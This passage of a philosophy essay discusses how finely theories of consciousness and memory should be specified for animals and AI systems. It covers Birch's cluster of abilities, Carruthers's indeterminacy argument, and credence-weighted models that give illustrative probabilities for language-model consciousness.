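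According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), two neurons connected to a small workspace with internal feedback already meet global workspace theory's functional criteria for consciousness. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who did much to develop the theory, has written that consciousness is "just brain-wide information sharing", a definition that would include very simple brains. He has also described the ability to report as a key feature of a conscious state, which might exclude every animal except humans. De Weerd (2024) compares these remarks in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness* and points out that the evidence from humans fits both.

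Henry Shevlin named this the specificity problem in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). He thinks it affects most scientific theories of consciousness, since animals and machines are unlikely to share the human arrangement exactly.

More experiments on healthy people won't reveal the right grain. In *Three Epistemic Problems for Any Universal Theory of Consciousness* (2025), Schwitzgebel imagines that scientists find some feature, X, to be necessary and sufficient for consciousness in humans. But all the humans they studied also had a metabolism, animal drives and a workspace of a certain size, so the scientists wouldn't know whether X is sufficient without those other features.

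Shevlin considers four responses, which the blog post *The specificity problem* (2022) summarises.

| Response | Which systems are conscious | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | Those with all or nearly all of the human arrangement | Excludes animals that seem clearly conscious |
| Liberalism | Any that fit the theory in its most general form | Includes the computers with synchronised clocks |
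| Incrementalism | Each to the degree that it resembles us | Many people think consciousness is either present or absent |
| Rejectionism | For other animals, there is no fact to find | Shevlin rejects this but admits he has no adequate reply |

Conservatism and liberalism recreate Block's dilemma, although Shevlin uses "liberalism" for a deliberate policy, not an error. Both have odd consequences, but De Weerd's better objection is that global workspace theory implies neither, so anyone who adopts one has chosen a grain without support from the theory.

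### Birch's dilemma and his alternative

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) describes a related trade-off, which he calls the dilemma of demandingness. People's reports of their experiences are good evidence that a complete human workspace is sufficient for consciousness, but no other animal has one. We could require less, perhaps by dropping the system for speech and then the one for understanding other minds. But to know when to stop, we would first need to know which animals and people with brain damage are conscious, which is what we wanted to use the theory to find out.

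Other theories start with a weaker condition, which many more animals could meet. Björn Merker proposed that the midbrain, which evolved long before the cortex, is sufficient for consciousness, and other researchers have extended the idea to insects. But Merker relied heavily on children born with severe damage to the cortex, who turned towards objects and seemed to recognise their families. These children can't report their experiences, and whatever cortex they still have might explain their behaviour. Critics also cite people with damage to the visual cortex who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, even though their midbrain is intact. The evidence that this weaker condition is sufficient is therefore poorer than the evidence for stronger ones.

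This dilemma is less severe for memory because an experimenter can observe a bee or a network recalling something, whereas nobody can directly observe its experiences. But the experimenter may still not know which details of human recall are essential.

Birch proposes to look for abilities without first stating a sufficient condition. His only assumption is that consciously perceiving something makes a cluster of abilities easier than perceiving it unconsciously does. He suggests three candidates for the cluster:

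- **Trace conditioning:** learning that one event follows another after a gap. In one experiment, people learned to blink in time for a puff of air that came a second after a tone, but only if they were aware of the connection.
- **Rapid reversal learning:** adapting quickly when a cue's meaning changes. People in another experiment managed this within 100 trials only when they consciously saw the cues.
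- **Cross-modal learning:** connecting information from different senses, such as a smell and a shape. The evidence that consciousness helps with this is inconclusive.

Finding these abilities in an animal would not be enough, because they might not depend on consciousness in that animal. Birch therefore recommends masking, which in humans means showing a second image so soon after the first that people don't notice the first. If masking removed all of these abilities in bees but left simpler learning intact, as it seems to in people, this would be evidence both that the masking had worked and that the abilities depended on consciousness.

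Bees have some of the abilities in the cluster. They can reverse a learned link between colours and nectar within 100 trials, and bumblebees that learned to associate a cross-shaped pattern of scent with food later preferred cross-shaped pictures. Honeybees can connect a smell with sugar that arrives five seconds later, though nobody had shown that they learn the length of the gap. In 2020 there was no evidence about masking in bees, and Birch declined to say whether they are conscious.

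Shevlin raises three objections to relying on such abilities. They might indicate consciousness in humans but not in very different species, an animal might be conscious without them, and an engineer could build a machine to display them. He suggests using the abilities to pick out candidates and then checking whether a candidate's inner workings fit a theory. If a lancelet, a simple fish-like animal, unexpectedly had several of them, we would examine its nervous system for something like a workspace. The strong candidates could also help set the theory's grain, if some version of the theory included them and excluded the weak ones.

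This approach is sensible, but it could still miss a conscious creature whose architecture no existing theory describes. It also adjusts the theory to fit the candidates while judging the candidates by the theory. De Weerd compares this to the way scientists have improved their measurements, using imperfect theories and imperfect observations to correct each other in stages. This can work, provided some of the observations can contradict the theory.

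A similar search could help with memory. If forgetting curves and the tendency to recall neighbouring items occurred together across species and were lost together after brain damage, that would be a reason to include both in one role. If they varied independently, a description that required both would seem too detailed.

### No fact to find

Peter Carruthers thinks the search for the right grain is a mistake where consciousness in other animals is concerned. He accepts global workspace theory and argues, in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, roughly as follows:

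1. Consciousness is nothing more than the broadcasting of a certain kind of content in a workspace.
2. A mental state is either conscious or not, with nothing in between.
3. Other animals' workspaces resemble ours more or less closely, and in different respects.
4. We form the concept of consciousness from our own experience, and nothing in our use of it determines how close a resemblance is enough.
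5. So there is no fact about whether other animals' mental states are conscious.

We could stipulate a boundary, but we wouldn't have discovered it. Carruthers adds that this doesn't matter, because someone who knew everything about how a bee's mind works would have nothing left to find out. He draws the same conclusion about infants and some people with brain damage.

According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers a central workspace common across species. He stresses differences in what receives the broadcast. For instance, he argues that thinking about one's own thoughts depends on the ability to understand other minds, and that there is little evidence of this ability outside primates.

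In *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness* (2020), Birch makes two objections to Carruthers. One is that Carruthers applies a double standard to two intuitions: that consciousness doesn't come in degrees, and that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it. He treats the intuition about degrees as beyond challenge but expects us to give up the one about facts. Birch's other objection is that consciousness might depend on a core broadcasting mechanism that many animals definitely share.

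The double standard weakens the argument. The core mechanism is only a possibility, and Carruthers could ask why the core should be enough. Birch's best answer is the cluster of abilities. If one core mechanism explained why these abilities are present or absent together in many species, we would have a reason to draw the boundary at that mechanism. In *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, Black similarly suggests defining the workspace by capacities that humans and animals share. He also observes that Carruthers's argument would apply to other cognitive theories of consciousness, which he takes as a sign that the argument proves too much.

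Birch doesn't rule out indeterminacy entirely. In separate work, he considers the view that consciousness is a physical property and that we can't establish this just by analysing the concept. He argues that if this view is correct, "consciousness" could refer to any of several properties that occur together in fully conscious humans but not in other animals. The moral status of many animals would then be indeterminate too.

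Carruthers's argument doesn't transfer directly to memory. The second premise is much less plausible for memory, because we don't identify memory only by our own experience of it, and we readily say that one person or animal remembers better than another. But the fourth premise has a counterpart, because our use of the word "memory" may not determine how much of the human role a network must share.

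### Dividing belief among grains

Someone who thinks there is a right grain but doesn't know which it is can divide her confidence among several. De Weerd applies this to global workspace theory, assuming for the example that the theory is true. A system with the full human arrangement might have a 0.9 probability of being conscious, while one that only shares information across its brain might have a probability of 0.2. A theorist can also include conditions she considers necessary. If she is convinced that broadcast messages must be consistent with one another, she might give a low probability to a system that broadcasts contradictions, even if it has all the human receiving systems.

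Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, agree about everything a certain network does. They consider three descriptions of the role of memory and give each a weight, their probability that it has the right grain.

| What the role requires | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coarse:** a cue retrieves what the system stored | 20% | 10% | Pass |
| **Middle:** what it retrieves also guides its actions | 50% | 20% | Pass |
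| **Fine:** it also forgets and recalls lists in the human pattern | 30% | 70% | Fail |
| **Probability that the network has memory** | **70%** | **30%** | |

Each probability is the sum of the weights on the grains at which the network passes. Both researchers would give 100 per cent to a healthy person who passed at all three grains and zero to a rock, so the weights matter only for candidates that pass at some grains and fail at others.

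The method also helps show which experiments are worth doing. Suppose Ana is only 60 per cent sure that the network passes at the middle grain. Her probability is then 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50 per cent, and a decisive test would raise it to 70 or lower it to 20. The same test could leave Ben at 30 or 10. He would learn less because he doubts that the middle grain is the right one.

### Five levels of description

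Chandaria and colleagues do something similar for consciousness, with their five levels in place of the three grains. Their formula is:

**P(C | E) = Σ P(L\* = i) × P(Cᵢ | E)**

C means the system is conscious, and E is the evidence about it. L\* is the critical level, so P(L\* = i) is the weight on level i. Cᵢ means the system has the organisation that theories at level i consider sufficient. We multiply the two probabilities for each level, and Σ means we add up the five results.

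The model uses 37 indicators, such as whether a system models itself or regulates its own body, to calculate a probability at each level rather than a pass or a fail. Evidence at one level also affects the probabilities at the others. If a system meets the requirements at one level, the model gives it an 80 per cent chance of meeting those at the next coarser level, before considering the evidence there. A stricter version set this chance at 100 per cent, but a person with complete paralysis can be conscious without showing it in behaviour. In Ana and Ben's example, by contrast, passing at a finer grain guarantees passing at a coarser one, because each description includes all the requirements of the one before.

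The illustrative results include two readings of current language models. An optimist accepts most of the indicators for behaviour and computation, while a sceptic accepts only that the models can pass conversational tests.

| System | Equal weights | 80% on behaviour and computation | 80% on the body and its environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
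| Language model, optimist's reading | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Language model, sceptic's reading | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Thermostat | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The figures for language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. On the optimist's figures, a model scores 0.397 when all five levels are weighted equally, which gives behaviour and computation 40 per cent of the weight together, and 0.793 when their share rises to 80 per cent. In effect, the model passes at those two levels and fails at the other three, so its score is almost exactly the weight someone chose to give those two.

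Chandaria and colleagues invented the readings of the evidence to show how the model behaves. They call the fly's indicators "fabricated", so 0.913 is not an estimate of how likely flies are to be conscious. The table is mainly useful for showing what people disagree about. The optimist and the sceptic disagree about what language models do, and research on the models' inner workings could bring them closer together. Further study of language models will not settle the disagreement between two optimists who use different weights, because they disagree about what consciousness requires.

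An earlier project, the Digital Consciousness Model, used a similar method with more systematic evidence. Chandaria and colleagues report that its median probability that language models from 2024 are conscious fell from 0.17 before considering the evidence to 0.08 afterwards. But such figures also depend on a choice of grain made earlier, when the theories are described. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) explains that the project describes each theory "at a fairly high level of generality", partly because versions of global workspace theory differ in how detailed their requirements are.

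### Where the weights come from

Some evidence can change the weights. De Weerd imagines a patient who has lost part of the full human mechanism to a brain injury but still reports everything we would expect of a conscious person. The lost part is then probably inessential, so a coarser reading deserves more weight. Luria's subject is similar evidence about memory, and Ben, who puts 70 per cent on a grain that includes typical forgetting, should lower that figure.

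Such cases help only when we are already confident that the person has the faculty, and they can't test features that all humans share. De Weerd suggests that animals could provide more evidence, for example if an animal with a very simple workspace showed all the abilities in Birch's cluster and lost them under masking. Researchers could also survey experts on how much weight they give each feature. This would be a better guide than one person's opinion, but it would measure only what experts believe, and they might all be relying on the same human cases.

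Ana and Ben get 70 and 30 per cent from identical observations, so the result is not a measurement of the network. If Ana measured its recall with two different instruments, she would expect similar answers. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the result depends on how someone divides up the options. With a third on each grain, the network has a 67 per cent probability of having memory. If Ana splits the fine grain into two, one that requires human forgetting and another that also requires human recall, the network fails at both, and equal weights give 50 per cent. All three original grains could also be wrong, and the table doesn't include that possibility.

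De Weerd is right that a theorist can make progress without first finding the one correct grain. But his method doesn't solve the specificity problem, because someone who has no idea how much of the human arrangement matters has no more reason to choose 0.2 than 0.5 for the simple system. The method does require her to state a figure that others can challenge.

### Unknown, indeterminate or a matter of degree

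Dividing belief among grains makes sense only if one of them is right. A man's height illustrates three different situations. From a distance, we may not know whether he is over 180 centimetres. If we measure him at exactly 180, there may be no fact about whether he is "tall". We can also avoid the word by giving his height, which is a matter of degree.

If the grain of memory is unknown, a verdict should include a probability and the weights behind it: "The network has memory if the coarse or middle description is right, but not if the fine one is. We think there is a 70 per cent chance that it has memory." This wording implies that some discovery could show Ana's weights to be better than Ben's. If neither can imagine such a discovery, their weights probably reflect how they prefer to use the word "memory".

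If the grain is indeterminate, a probability is misleading, because there is no fact to be uncertain about. A better verdict would be: "The network matches human memory in retrieval and in guiding action but not in forgetting, and nothing settles whether that counts as memory." The verdict can still be definite when every reasonable grain gives the same result: the system has memory if it passes at all of them and lacks it if it fails at all of them. In the remaining cases, someone who needs a yes or no, perhaps to write a regulation, can stipulate a grain and say so.

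If memory comes in degrees, the verdict should say how much and in what respect: "After a day, the network recalls more word pairs than most people do, but it adjusts its plans less often when a record changes." A resemblance score of 70 per cent is not a 70 per cent probability, since someone could be completely certain of the score. Carruthers notes that one animal's mind may be closer to ours in some ways and another's in others, which is a further reason to score each respect separately.

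A researcher may not know which of these situations she is in. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the grain is indeterminate, and keeps her weights for the case where it is determinate. Overall, she then thinks there is a 49 per cent chance that the network has memory, a 21 per cent chance that it lacks it, and a 30 per cent chance that there is no fact either way. If she reported only the 49 per cent, readers would assume she saw a 51 per cent chance that the network has no memory.
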